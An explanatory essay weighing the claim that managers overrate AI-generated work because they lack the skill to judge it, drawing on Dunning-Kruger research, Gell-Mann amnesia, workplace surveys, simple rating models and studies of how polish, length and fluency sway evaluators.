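# Do managers overrate AI output because it exceeds their own skills?

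## What does the claim say, and what would show it to be true?

Generative AI can now draft most of the documents a manager reads. People who do that kind of work for a living often complain that managers think too highly of the results. They argue that a manager who could not have written the contract, the budget or the short story is impressed to see one produced in seconds, and for the same reason cannot see what is wrong with it. The complaint is partly a grievance about bosses, but it also makes a testable claim about how people judge work they could not do themselves.

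### The complaint and its origin

The complaint dates from less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when Gizmodo (2023) published an interview whose subject thought executives were "disconnected from work-product" and found generative AI funny because it has "the appearance of intelligence". Later writers connected the two remarks. Walton, in *AI is a Dunning–Kruger Amplifier*, argues that the people furthest from software design, including senior managers and consultants, are the most confident that AI can replace deep technical work. Walton links this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding, whose cause is disputed, that people who do worst at a task overestimate their own performance most.

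The newsletter writer Ed Zitron makes the harshest version of the claim in two essays. *The Era Of The Business Idiot* begins with a press profile of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who reportedly loads podcast transcripts into the company's AI assistant and chats about the episodes instead of listening to them. In the sequel, *Revenge of The Business Idiot*, he argues that a product that imitates work convincingly is enough to win over managers and executives, because they do little of the work themselves and so "have little idea what work looks like". His argument is polemical, and he presents no measurements to support it.

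The best-known statement of the claim comes from Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box. On 24 May 2026, according to the IT news site it-daily, he posted that chief executives are "uniquely prone to AI psychosis", a slang term for an inflated belief in what AI can do. Angelo (2026) reports in *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering from 'AI psychosis'* that Levie's reason was their distance from "the last mile of work". They see the "happy path", a programmer's phrase for what happens when nothing goes wrong, while other people have to review the code, fix the bugs, remove calls to software libraries that the AI invented, strike out risky clauses and connect new contracts to old ones.

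Zitron quotes Levie's post in support, but the two describe different failings. Levie's chief executive may judge the generated contract quite accurately as a draft, and be wrong only in thinking that the draft is most of the job. Levie's remedy is for chief executives to use AI heavily until they have encountered the follow-up work themselves. That would do much less for Zitron's manager, who cannot recognise a bad clause. Zillman (2026), in *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They're hardly using it themselves*, reported that American business leaders on average use AI less often than their workers, which suggests that they may lack experience with the tool as well as the task.

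The claim is related to an older idea, "Gell-Mann amnesia", which the novelist Michael Crichton (2002) described in a speech on 26 April 2002. A reader finds a newspaper article full of errors because he knows the subject well (physics for Crichton's friend Murray Gell-Mann, show business for Crichton). He then turns to the foreign news and believes it. Crichton admitted that he used a famous physicist's name to make the effect sound more important, and he said at the start of the speech that he would make a series of assertions without factual support. The term therefore names an anecdote that many people recognise, but the speech is not evidence for the effect.

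Several writers have since applied the idea to AI. Nielsen's *The "A" in "AI" Stands For Amnesia* describes a user who catches a chatbot in several mistakes, opens a new chat and trusts the next answer. King's *AI and the Gell-Mann amnesia effect* (2025) is closer to Crichton's version. King, a consultant who assesses public programmes, finds that AI drafts on his own subject are never quite right, yet he accepted a chatbot's advice on gluten-free flour for fish batter without questioning it.

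Gell-Mann amnesia compares a person's judgment inside their own field with their judgment outside it, whereas the complaint about managers compares managers with other people. If Crichton was right, an engineer reading AI-written marketing copy is as likely to overrate it as any chief executive, and rank matters only because managers spend more of their day outside the field they trained in.

### Four links

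For the complaint to be right as its holders make it, four things have to be true:

1. Managers are less skilled at the task than the people who do it.
2. Less skilled evaluators tell good work from bad less well.
3. Their errors favour AI work.
4. The gap in skill causes those errors, and not some other feature of being a manager.

Here, an evaluator is anyone who judges a piece of work, whatever their job title. A domain expert is someone trained and practised in the kind of work being judged. A non-specialist lacks that training but may be a professional in another field. Managers are not necessarily non-specialists, since many used to do the work they now supervise. A finance director who reads a budget, for example, is a domain expert.

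Whether less skilled people are worse at judging work depends on the work. King could not assess the advice about flour when he received it, but he could judge the batter, which he found crispy but a little bland. He worried more about an AI-written literature review on a subject the reader does not know, because the reader cannot detect the errors by reading it and any work based on the review will repeat them.

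The claim depends mostly on the direction of managers' errors. A manager who cannot judge contracts will make mistakes about them, but if those mistakes are random, the manager will rate AI work too low as often as too high. The claim therefore needs a reason why the errors would tend toward overrating. The reason usually proposed is that AI work is strong in polish, the qualities anyone can see, such as fluency, layout, length and a confident tone, and weaker in soundness, which is whether the content is correct, complete and fit for its purpose.

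### Overrating, discrimination and severity

Overrating means giving a piece of work a higher mark than a stated standard supports. Without a standard, there is no way to tell whether a manager's enthusiasm is deserved. A manager who gives an AI-written budget nine out of ten has overrated it only if it deserves less than nine by the standard.

Two other properties of an evaluator are easy to confuse with overrating. Discrimination is how well an evaluator's marks separate better work from worse. Severity is how low the marks are on all work, whoever or whatever made it. An evaluator who ranks ten reports perfectly but marks each one two points too high has good discrimination and low severity. People who complain that managers overrate AI output tend not to distinguish the two. Walton alleges poor discrimination when writing that AI code can look right while being dangerously wrong, and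 that only experience reveals it. Zitron's claim that people who admire AI output tend to have low standards is about severity, since such people would be just as pleased with mediocre work from a human.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science (2026)* shows how these properties can be told apart in practice, although its evaluators were AI models marking research ideas, not managers. The models showed both weak discrimination and low severity, bunching their marks in the upper middle of the scale, while human experts marked weak ideas harshly. The models also scored AI-written hypotheses as more novel than human ones, by 7.30 to 6.20 for one model and 6.67 to 4.36 for another, and the experts' judgements did not support the difference. Of these patterns, only the higher novelty scores might reflect favour towards AI.

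### What counts as the right mark

A study of overrating has to get its standard from somewhere, and each of the available sources has a weakness.

Researchers can plant errors in a document and see whether evaluators find them, or at least mark the document down. This gives an exact standard, because the researchers know what is wrong and where. But planted errors may not resemble the ones AI systems make. The method also tests only whether evaluators detect errors. A report with no false statements can still answer the wrong question, and a short story has no comparable errors to plant.

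Later results, such as whether a diagnosis proved right or a budget held, avoid that artificiality. But they take time, and they depend on luck and on what people did next as well as on the quality of the work. Managers also choose which proposals go ahead, so rejected proposals produce no results to compare.

The remaining option, expert consensus, is available for almost any kind of work, but it fails when experts disagree. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis (2026)*, experts marked research plans that AI systems had written for a lung-cancer problem, to test whether systems with added "skills" did better than the same systems without them. The difference between the two sets of plans was smaller than the average disagreement between two experts marking the same plan. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was below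 zero for overall quality, which means the experts' marks barely distinguished one plan from another. The paper offers several possible reasons, including a poor rating form, too little training of the raters and plans too similar to tell apart. If experts disagree this much, a manager who departs from their average has not clearly made a mistake. Also, where domain experts set the standard, they cannot by definition overrate or underrate anything as a group, however they feel about a technology that competes with them.

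### Hiding the source

Evaluators may react to the words "written by AI" as well as to the writing. The label effect is the change in their judgement caused only by telling them that AI or a person made the work. Researchers measure it by putting different labels on identical work. In a blind evaluation, evaluators judge the work without being told who or what made it.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative? (2026)* used blinding. Expert and lay judges compared pairs of excerpts with the same content, one by a person and one by AI. The researchers never disclosed which was which, because earlier work had found a bias about AI writing. If managers overrate AI output because they lack the skill to see its flaws, they should still overrate it when they don't know it came from AI. If they favour it only when it is labelled as AI, that suggests the cause is a belief about AI.

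Blinding works only if evaluators cannot guess which work is AI-generated, and they generally guess badly. *Is it Cake or is it AI? (2026)* reviews one study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57 per cent of AI-written academic texts and 64 per cent of human-written ones, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. In another study it reviews, a few experienced surgical reviewers struggled to tell AI-generated abstracts from real ones. Even so, if domain experts spot AI work more often than managers do, part of the gap between their ratings in a supposedly blind study would come from recognising the work as AI-generated.

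### Why a raw gap proves little

The figures people cite most readily for the complaint come from an August 2026 survey of 5,002 American office workers who use AI, conducted by Charter, a workplace research and media company. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reported that 32.8 per cent of executives and 34.8 per cent of managers said they trust AI more than their own judgement, against 16.3 per cent of staff who manage nobody. The gap is large, but as Peck points out, it is a gap in what people say about their trust. No one checked any work. Such trust can also be justified, since a person who knows that he knows little about a task is right to prefer a competent system's judgement to his own.

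The gap also doesn't identify a cause. In *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026), Brian Elliott, who co-led the survey, offers explanations that have little to do with skill. Leaders are under pressure to answer quickly, and they mostly need summaries and high-level answers, which AI does well, while their staff deal in specifics, where it fails more often. Leaders also claim to check AI output more than workers do (81 per cent against 71 say they always or usually check it), yet are 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubt. Using output despite doubting it is not overrating it, and Elliott attributes this behaviour to less fear of losing their jobs over a mistake.

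Even ratings of actual work can mislead. Suppose a manager and a domain expert each rate one piece of AI work and one piece of human work out of ten.

| | AI work | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 7 | 6 |
| Domain expert | 5 | 5 |
| Manager minus expert | 2 | 1 |

The manager's score is two points above the comparison score for the AI work and one point above it for the human work. AI cannot explain the gap on the human work, which reflects a difference in how severely the raters score. Only one of the two points on the AI work is therefore specific to AI ((7 − 5) − (6 − 5) = 1).

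That one point still does not settle who is mistaken. If both pieces deserved a 5, the manager overrated both, and the AI work by more. If the AI work deserved a 6 and the human work a 5, the manager was a point too lenient on each and did not favour AI, and the expert marked the AI work a point too low.

A manager who can't tell good work from bad can also appear to favour AI. Suppose an expert correctly gives the AI work a 4 and the human work an 8, while the manager, unable to tell them apart, gives both a 6. The same subtraction, (6 − 4) − (6 − 8), now gives four points of apparent favour towards AI, though the manager has expressed no preference. If the expert's two scores were swapped, the manager would appear biased against AI by the same amount. Someone making the complaint could fairly answer that bad AI work was still accepted, which is what they were complaining about. That is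 true, but the same manager would also have accepted bad human work and failed to recognise good AI work.

### The ideal study

To test the whole claim, a study would have managers and domain experts grade the same pieces of work, some by AI and some by people, with strong and weak examples of each. The researchers would establish the quality of every piece beforehand, preferably by more than one standard. The evaluators would grade each piece without being told who or what produced it, then guess its source afterwards so that the researchers could check whether the blinding worked. Every evaluator would also do a version of the task, graded by independent markers, so that the researchers could measure skill instead of inferring it from job titles.

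Each link can then be tested separately. The graded tasks show whether the managers are less skilled. Comparing those grades with the gap between the marks people give to strong and weak work shows whether more skilled people are better at telling the two apart. The errors favour AI if managers overmark AI work by more than they overmark human work of equal quality. If skill is the cause, managers who do the task well should mark like the experts, and experts who do it badly should mark like the less skilled managers. If managers favour AI however well they do the task, the cause is something else, perhaps the pressures that Elliott describes.

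Skill might still be correlated with something else, such as experience with AI tools. A test modelled on Crichton's newspaper reader could reduce this problem. Each manager would mark work from the field they trained in and work from another field. Their rank, temperament and experience with AI would be the same in both cases, and the main difference would be how much they know about the work.

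## Can people recognise a skill they lack?

The complaint about managers assumes that people need some skill at a job to judge whether someone else has done it well. Defenders of this idea usually cite the research behind the Dunning-Kruger effect. Most of that research concerns how people rate themselves, with only a small part on how they rate other people's work, as managers do.

The Dunning-Kruger effect in its popular form also fits the complaint badly, because people who show it do not know that they lack a skill. A manager who admires an AI-written contract because he could not have written it is aware of what he lacks. If he showed the effect, he would believe he could have drafted the contract himself and would have no reason to be in awe of it. The complaint depends instead on the cause that psychologists proposed for the effect, an inability to tell good work from bad.

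### The original argument

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) argued that in many fields a person needs the same knowledge to judge a task as to do it. A writer who does not know a rule of grammar will break it and will not notice when anyone else does. People generally choose the answer that looks best to them, so if they cannot see that it is wrong, they assume they have done well.

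The two psychologists tested the argument in four studies of Cornell University undergraduates. Students took a test and then estimated their percentile, meaning the percentage of fellow students they had beaten. In three of the studies, they also guessed how many questions they had answered correctly. The figures below are averages for the lowest-scoring quarter, except for the number of students who took each test.

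| Test | Students tested | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Answers right | Answers they thought right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12 | 58 | n/a | n/a |
| Logic, law-school entrance questions | 45 | 12 | 62 | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Logic, card problems | 140 | 13 | 53 | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

The top quarter made the opposite mistake. On the grammar test they averaged the 89th percentile but guessed they were in the 70th. Kruger and Dunning think these students judged their own answers fairly well but underestimated their rank because they assumed everyone else had found the questions just as easy.

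The humour test is closer to a manager's job than it sounds, because the students judged other people's work. They rated 30 jokes, and Kruger and Dunning scored them on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The bottom quarter were therefore poor evaluators who thought they were slightly better than average. The standard was shaky, though, because only eight comedians sent in ratings, and Kruger and Dunning dropped one whose ratings hardly correlated with the others'.

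### Marking other people's tests

In one part of the paper, Kruger and Dunning directly tested how people judge each other's performance. Four to six weeks after the grammar test, they brought back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top. They gave each student five tests that classmates had completed, with the same average score and spread as the whole group's, and told the students that these tests were representative. The students estimated how many of the 20 answers on each test were right.

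Kruger and Dunning then correlated each student's five marks with the five true scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the marks rose and fell exactly in step with the scores, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The average correlation was 0.37 for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong students. The weak students' marks were off by 17.4 questions in total over the five tests and the strong students' by 9.2, or about 3.5 and 1.8 questions per test.

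So the students who were bad at grammar were worse at telling good tests from bad ones, as the complaint requires. They could still judge quality to some extent, since their correlation of 0.37 was well above zero. Both differences were statistically significant, but with only 36 students marking five tests each, the true differences could be much smaller or larger than the measured ones.

Kruger and Dunning added up the sizes of students' marking errors, ignoring whether the marks were too high or too low. A student who marked every test four questions too high would have the same total as one who marked every test four too low. Their experiment, the best-known one on unskilled people judging others, therefore doesn't show whether such people overrate others' work, as managers are said to do with AI output.

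The experiment was also a favourable test of the theory, because taking a multiple-choice grammar test and marking one are almost the same task. In both, the student has to decide which option is right. A manager reviewing a budget has other ways to judge it, such as checking whether the totals add up, comparing the figures with last year's, or asking the author to explain them.

After the marking, the students looked at their own tests again. The strong students raised their estimated percentile from 69.5 to 79.7, which was closer to the truth. The weak students raised theirs from 60.5 to 65.4, which was further from the truth, though the change was not statistically significant. They had seen better work but still did not recognise what was wrong with their own. If the same holds in offices, the least skilled managers will benefit least from comparing a poor AI report with a good human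 one.

Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, describes a study he ran with Deanna Caputo that looks more like office work. They planted varying numbers of flaws in the methods of four studies, sent the studies to psychology graduate students to critique, and then asked the students how well they had done. The students didn't take the flaws they had missed into account when judging their own critiques. When the researchers pointed these flaws out, the students lowered their ratings of their own skill, except for the skills they used in their own research. The students were well into their professional training, so people beyond the beginner stage can also be unaware of what they have overlooked.

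People can also be much better at spotting some types of error than others. Dunning cites an exercise by Watts, Rush and Wright in which first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched a video of their work with an instructor. Of the errors the instructor saw, the students caught 92 per cent of those involving gloves, but only 24 per cent of those involving cleaning solutions and 15 per cent of those involving swabs. The students were reviewing their own work, but a manager reviewing someone else's could also catch most errors of one kind and few of another.

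### What ten minutes of teaching changed

A comparison of weak and strong students cannot prove that skill improves judgement, because the strong students may have been more careful. In their last study, Kruger and Dunning therefore changed the students' skill. They gave 140 students ten card problems called Wason selection tasks. In one, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the student has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, since a vowel on the back of the 4 would break the rule.

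A random half of the students then spent about ten minutes on a written lesson in solving such problems, while the other half did something unrelated. Everyone then marked each of their own ten answers right or wrong. Among those who had originally scored worst, students who took the lesson judged 9.3 of the ten correctly, against 3.5 for those who did not. The lesson also cut their estimate of how many they had got right from 5.3 to 1.0, while the low scorers who did not take it raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

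The students had already written their answers, so the lesson could only have changed their ability to judge them. This is the paper's best evidence that lack of skill causes bad judgement, rather than just occurring alongside it. But the students were judging their own answers, and few kinds of office work depend on a single technique that a person can learn in ten minutes.

The untaught students overrated their work, but they had got almost every problem wrong, so there was little room to underrate it.

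### When people can judge what they cannot do

Kruger and Dunning did not think their argument held for every skill. Basketball coaches can understand the game without being able to dunk, and art appraisers can judge calligraphy they lack the steady hand to produce. Doing these tasks takes more than knowledge, so a person who can't do them may still know enough to judge them.

The complaint about managers often ignores the difference between being unable to do the work and being unable to judge it. A manager may be too slow with spreadsheets to build a financial model but still see at once that the growth rate in one is absurd. Her inability to produce the work is weak evidence that she cannot judge it, unless she lacks the knowledge that the judgement depends on. A manager who could not write a contract or make a diagnosis probably does lack that knowledge. This is less clear for a short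 story, since many good editors do not write fiction.

People also need to know a little about a subject before they overestimate themselves at it. Hardly anyone thinks they can translate Slovenian proverbs, one of Kruger and Dunning's examples. Dunning contrasts heart surgery, which few people would volunteer to perform, with managing a football team, which many fans think they could do better than the manager. If this also applies to judging work, managers should be most likely to overestimate themselves on work that feels half familiar, such as marketing copy or a strategy paper. They are more likely to send a tax calculation to a specialist.

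### Failing to recognise the best work

In later research, Dunning asked whether people can recognise someone who knows more than they do. He called the difficulty of doing so the Cassandra quandary, after the Trojan princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. In SmartPlanet's *Q&A* interview, he described how his laboratory tested it. People took a logic test, then looked at other students' completed tests and estimated how many answers each student had got right. Nearly everyone recognised the student with four right out of 20, but the student with all 20 right got an average estimate of only 12 or 13. Offering up to $50 for correct estimates made no difference.

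Dunning's explanation is that people treat their own answers as correct, so when a better student disagrees with them, they count it as the student's mistake. An example shows how well this fits. An evaluator who would get 13 of the 20 questions right, and who marks everyone against his own answers, gives a perfect test 13 because it matches his answers on 13 questions. He would also mark a test with four right answers, and if each question has five options and the two people's mistakes are unrelated, his answers will match about 2.6 of the right answers and about 1.4 of the wrong ones. He therefore gives that test 4, which is correct.

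The result changes if both people fall for the same tempting wrong answers. If the poor test contains all seven of the evaluator's mistakes, he gives it 11 instead of 4. On this account, evaluators overrate bad work when they would have made the same mistakes. Whether a manager overrates an AI-written analysis would then depend more on whether the manager shares its errors than on how many it contains.

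In *On Identifying Human Capital*, Dunning (2015) reviews research on what he calls the "flawed evaluator". He concludes that organisations have trouble recognising their most expert people, and that following the majority view can mislead them when too few people can identify the best idea.

Dunning's participants recognised bad work but gave excellent work an ordinary mark, which is a different mistake from the overrating described in the complaint. However, his account in the interview gives no sample sizes, and a logic test has clear right answers, unlike a consulting report.

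### The statistical dispute

Critics have long argued over what causes the Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which low scorers overestimate their own scores. Several of the causes they propose would produce this pattern even if low scorers were no worse than anyone else at judging themselves.

The most common objection is regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one will on average be less extreme on the other. Kruger and Dunning accepted in their original paper that this "virtually guarantees" some overestimation at the bottom. Their first logic test shows how large this effect can be. The bottom quarter had 9.6 answers right and guessed 14.2, while the top quarter had 16.9 right and guessed 14.0. Because both groups guessed about 14, the weak students overestimated their scores and the strong students underestimated theirs. The essay *The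 Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* argues that even random guesses would produce this pattern, because a person's overestimate is the guess minus the score, so a graph of overestimates against scores has the score on both axes.

Regression to the mean alone should make the errors at the top and bottom about equal, but in percentiles they were not. On the same logic test, the bottom quarter belonged at the 12th percentile and placed themselves at the 62nd, 50 points too high. The top quarter belonged at the 86th and placed themselves at the 68th, 18 points too low. A general belief in being better than average would explain the difference, because if everyone claims a place in the 60s, the people at the bottom will be much further off than the people at the top. An article in Scientific American argues on these grounds that comparing people with their peers grossly exaggerates the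 overestimation at the bottom.

Burson, Larrick and Klayman combined the two objections in 2006. They proposed that people have only a vague idea of their rank, and guess high when a task feels easy and low when it feels hard. On hard tasks, weak performers should then estimate their rank fairly accurately and strong performers should be the least accurate, the reverse of the usual pattern. According to Dunning, their three experiments largely supported this.

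Weak performers' estimates may also just be noisier than other people's, without being biased upward. Scores cannot go below zero, so a student with almost no right answers can make a large error only by guessing too high. Averaged over many such students, random error will look like overconfidence.

Dunning replies that calling the effect regression only renames it, because that doesn't explain why people's guesses follow their scores so loosely. Ehrlinger and colleagues (2008) tested whether luck was part of the reason, since a low score sometimes means only a bad day. Correcting for that unreliability made almost no difference. Low scorers also overestimate how many questions they got right, which involves no comparison with other people, and they still did so when Ehrlinger and colleagues offered $100 for an exact guess. In response to Burson's group, Dunning argues that their studies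 relied mostly on trivia questions, where people can tell when they have no idea.

In a talk reproduced in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), Dunning adds evidence from chess. Players have official ratings that predict how often they will beat one another, which makes the ratings an unusually good measure of skill. Players still tend to think their rating understates their ability, by up to 180 points on average.

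These replies make it hard to dismiss the overestimation as an accident of measurement. They are weaker evidence that poor performers judge themselves less accurately than strong ones, because if everybody guesses 14, nobody has much insight. Asking people about single answers instead of totals gives better evidence. Dunning lists studies of bridge players, clinicians, pharmacy graduates and others in which stronger performers were better at telling which of their answers or decisions were good, but also cites two papers that found no such difference. The card-problem lesson also counts against regression as a full explanation, because it changed the students' estimates without changing their scores.

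### Which objections matter for judging others

Much of this dispute has no bearing on managers who judge AI work, because it concerns how people rate themselves. Thinking oneself better than average is no reason to mark a classmate's grammar test too high. People can also rate others too generously, but that is a separate matter of how strictly they mark, and it is not peculiar to the unskilled. Dunning reports that both weak and strong performers overestimated how well their peers had done, the strong ones by 26 per cent on average.

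Regression to the mean does not explain why the weak students in the grammar study marked other people's tests less accurately. Kruger and Dunning compared the students' marks with other people's scores, so no student's own score was on both sides of the comparison. If some of the 17 weak students had merely been unlucky on the first test, the real difference between the groups would be larger than the measured one. The suggestion that weak performers are only noisier is not an objection here, because marking other people's work noisily means failing to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

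Regression to the mean is again a problem when testing whether people mark too high or too low. Evaluators who struggle to tell good work from bad give bad work middling marks, so a researcher who showed non-specialists only bad AI reports could easily conclude, wrongly, that they favour AI.

### Overconfidence in work done with ChatGPT

Walton calls AI a Dunning-Kruger amplifier, which implies that it widens the gap between unskilled people's confidence and their ability. Fernandes and colleagues tested a similar idea in two experiments, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. They gave logic problems like those in law-school entrance exams to 246 people in one experiment and 452 in the other, some with ChatGPT to help and some without.

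According to the summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), people with ChatGPT in the first experiment scored about three points higher than a normal baseline but overestimated their scores by about four points. The usual pattern, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, weakened or disappeared, and people at every skill level overestimated themselves. This does not match Walton's picture, in which overconfidence is concentrated among the people who know least.

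The result also concerns a different judgement from the one in the complaint. Participants estimated how well they had done with help, after working through the problems and deciding which suggestions to accept. They had put some effort into the answers and had a reason to think well of them, unlike a manager reading a report that an employee made with AI. The result would apply more directly to a chief executive who writes his own strategy memo with a chatbot and thinks it excellent.

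Overconfidence can even make people undervalue AI. Koch cites a 249-person experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which people who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. We would expect this from people who judge every answer by comparing it with their own.

### Why poor discrimination does not inflate marks

Even if managers are worse than domain experts at telling good work from bad, they won't necessarily overrate work, as a simple model of a sensible evaluator shows.

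Let the quality of reports average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two-thirds of them fall between 40 and 60. The evaluator knows this. When she reads a report she forms an impression of it, the signal, which equals its true quality plus a random error with standard deviation *e*. If quality and error both follow the usual bell curve, her best estimate is

estimate = 50 + *k* × (signal − 50), where *k* = 100 / (100 + *e*²).

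The 100 is the variance of quality, 10 squared, and *k* is the weight she should give to her own impression, with the rest going to what she already knew about reports in general. For a domain expert with *e* = 5, *k* is 100/125, or 0.8. For a non-specialist with *e* = 20, it is 100/500, or 0.2, so her estimate should stay close to 50 whatever she thinks of the report.

| True quality | Expert's average mark | Non-specialist's average mark |
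|---|---|---|
| 70 | 66 | 54 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 34 | 46 |

The non-specialist overrates the worst report by 16 points and underrates the best by the same amount. Her marks across all the reports average 50, which is the correct average.

She could still do some of the harm that people complain about. If an expert colleague writes a report worth 70 points and an AI system produces one worth 50, the true difference is 20 points, but on average she sees a difference of four. She may well decide that the colleague is not worth the money. She has undervalued the colleague's report, much as Dunning's participants undervalued the perfect test, but she has not overrated the AI report.

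The model assumes that she knows how unreliable her impressions are, and Dunning's research gives reason to doubt that. If she wrongly gives her impressions the expert's weight of 0.8, her average marks match the expert's, at 66 for the best report and 34 for the worst, but any single mark will typically be 16 points too high or too low. She is then a worse evaluator, but she still doesn't overrate reports on average. Overrating would appear if she read many drafts and kept the one she liked best, because an error in that draft's favour would probably be part of why she liked it.

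Expecting too much of AI would also push her marks up. Suppose both evaluators believe that AI reports average 60 when they actually average 50. The expert corrects most of the mistake and gives a typical AI report 52, while the non-specialist, properly weighting her impression at 0.2, gives it 58. Her lack of skill contributes to the overrating only because she expected too much of AI. If she had expected too little, her lack of skill would have kept her marks too low.

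Polish could push the errors upward, and so could people's tendency to believe what they read. Patton and Dunning describe an experiment from Dunning's talk in which one group judged whether scientific headlines were true, such as "Pure alcohol contains more calories than fat", and another group judged the same headlines reversed. Only one version of each can be right, so without this tendency the shares of people who called each version true should average 50 per cent. For most headlines the average was well above that. People who knew more science were somewhat better at accepting the true headlines, but their main advantage was in rejecting the false ones.

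That is a reason to expect non-specialists to overrate documents that contain false statements. It applies whoever wrote the document, so it would favour AI work over human work only if the AI work contained more false statements or made them easier to believe.

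## Why would AI work look better than it is to someone who cannot check it?

Poor judgement alone would lead managers to underrate AI work about as often as they overrate it. Polish could make overrating more common, because people who cannot check a document have to judge it by how it looks.

Presentation is a fairly good guide to the quality of a human author's work. Someone who knows a subject and takes trouble over a report usually also writes clear sentences, labels the tables and corrects the typing errors, so a sloppy report is often a bad one. A language model writes fluently whether or not the content is right, so anyone who still takes fluent writing as a sign of knowledge and care will overrate its output.

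### A worked example

Suppose an AI report scores 90 for polish and 50 for soundness, and a human report scores 60 and 70. Each evaluator's mark is a weighted average of the two scores. A domain expert, who can check the content, weights polish at 0.2 and soundness at 0.8, while a non-specialist weights them at 0.7 and 0.3.

| | AI report | Human report |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 90 | 60 |
| Soundness | 50 | 70 |
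| Expert's mark | 58 | 68 |
| Non-specialist's mark | 78 | 63 |

The expert prefers the human report by 10 points, and the non-specialist prefers the AI report by 15. A reader ranks the AI report first once the weight they put on polish passes 0.4. If the expert's marks are the standard, the non-specialist has overrated the AI report by 20 points and underrated the human one by 5. She would have given the same 78 to a human consultant's report with the same scores, so her mark doesn't depend on her opinion of AI or on knowing that it wrote one of the reports.

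Her heavy reliance on polish may be quite reasonable. Suppose that among human-written reports, polish and soundness both average 60, vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.6. For someone who can see only the polish, the best estimate of soundness is

estimate = 60 + 0.6 × (polish − 60).

This gives 78 for the AI report and 60 for the human one, close to the marks in the table. Suppose every AI report scores 90 for polish, but their soundness averages 60, the same as for human reports. She will give each of them 78, which is 18 points too high on average. Her rule holds only for human authors, so her errors no longer cancel out as they did for the sensible evaluator, who knew how good reports were on average.

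The same rule underrates people who know their subject but write badly. A researcher working in a second language might produce a report that scores 40 for polish and 70 for soundness, and the rule would estimate its soundness at 48. If she has an AI system tidy the prose and the polish score rises to 90, the estimate rises to 78, which is much closer to the true score of 70.

### Polish and quality in scientific papers

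Polished writing no longer seems to be a reliable sign of quality in scientific papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review. They used software to detect signs of AI wording in the abstracts, and measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length. Among papers with no sign of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2024 showed the same reversal.

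These findings are correlations, and complexity is only one part of polish. Scientists with weak results may rely more on AI, or reviewers may mark down prose that sounds like AI. In either case, complex AI-assisted writing did not impress the reviewers. But they were specialists, so we can't infer from their scores whether non-specialists still take such writing as a sign of quality.

### Which features earn marks

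*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing people who cannot check. The researchers showed 301 people, most without expertise in the subjects, an AI system's answers to factual questions along with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the system's usual explanations. In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. How certain an explanation sounded also affected people's confidence.

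This is good evidence that surface features can mislead, because every question had a known answer. But all the explanations came from AI, so the experiments cannot show whether people would trust a human's long explanation less. The experiments also had no group of experts for comparison.

Four other studies give a better idea of which features evaluators reward in written work, although none of them compared experts with non-specialists.

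The first was an experiment on whether people write differently when they expect AI to grade them. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) had 208 online workers write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs. Three graduate students and GPT-4o, then the most advanced ChatGPT model, graded every caption out of nine for how interesting, effortful and accurate it was. Captions that were 100 characters longer scored about one point higher with the students and half a point higher with the AI. The students also gave higher grades to captions containing pasted text, which the researchers treated as a sign of outside help, including from AI. Longer captions may have deserved some of their higher grades, since they can describe more of the picture and effort was one of the criteria.

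Ordinary users also tend to rate longer responses higher. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 AI responses in late 2023. Each person rated up to four models' answers to the same request on a scale of 1 to 100. Of the 12 features measured, length had the strongest association with the ratings. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, while lists and headings were associated with an increase of about two points. People also saw longer responses as slightly more factual and informative. The density of numbers and names in a response, a rough measure of how much information it contained, had almost no relation to how factual people thought it was.

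In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve paragraphs from research papers published before ChatGPT. Twenty researchers in the same field each compared 20 pairs of originals and rewrites, and two people judged each pair. The two versions made largely the same argument, so differences in the ratings mostly reflect the wording.

| Quality | Preference for the AI rewrite (Cohen's *d*) |
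|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.38 |
| Excitement | 0.26 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.10 |

Cohen's *d* is the average preference divided by the spread of the ratings, and values around 0.2 are usually considered small. The difference for trustworthiness was not statistically significant, so these experts liked the new wording but hardly trusted the text more for it, as one would expect from people who give polish little weight. Non-specialists might have trusted it more, but Miletić and Falk did not test any. They did notice that the model often removed references when asked to improve a text, so a rewrite can be more polished but harder to check.

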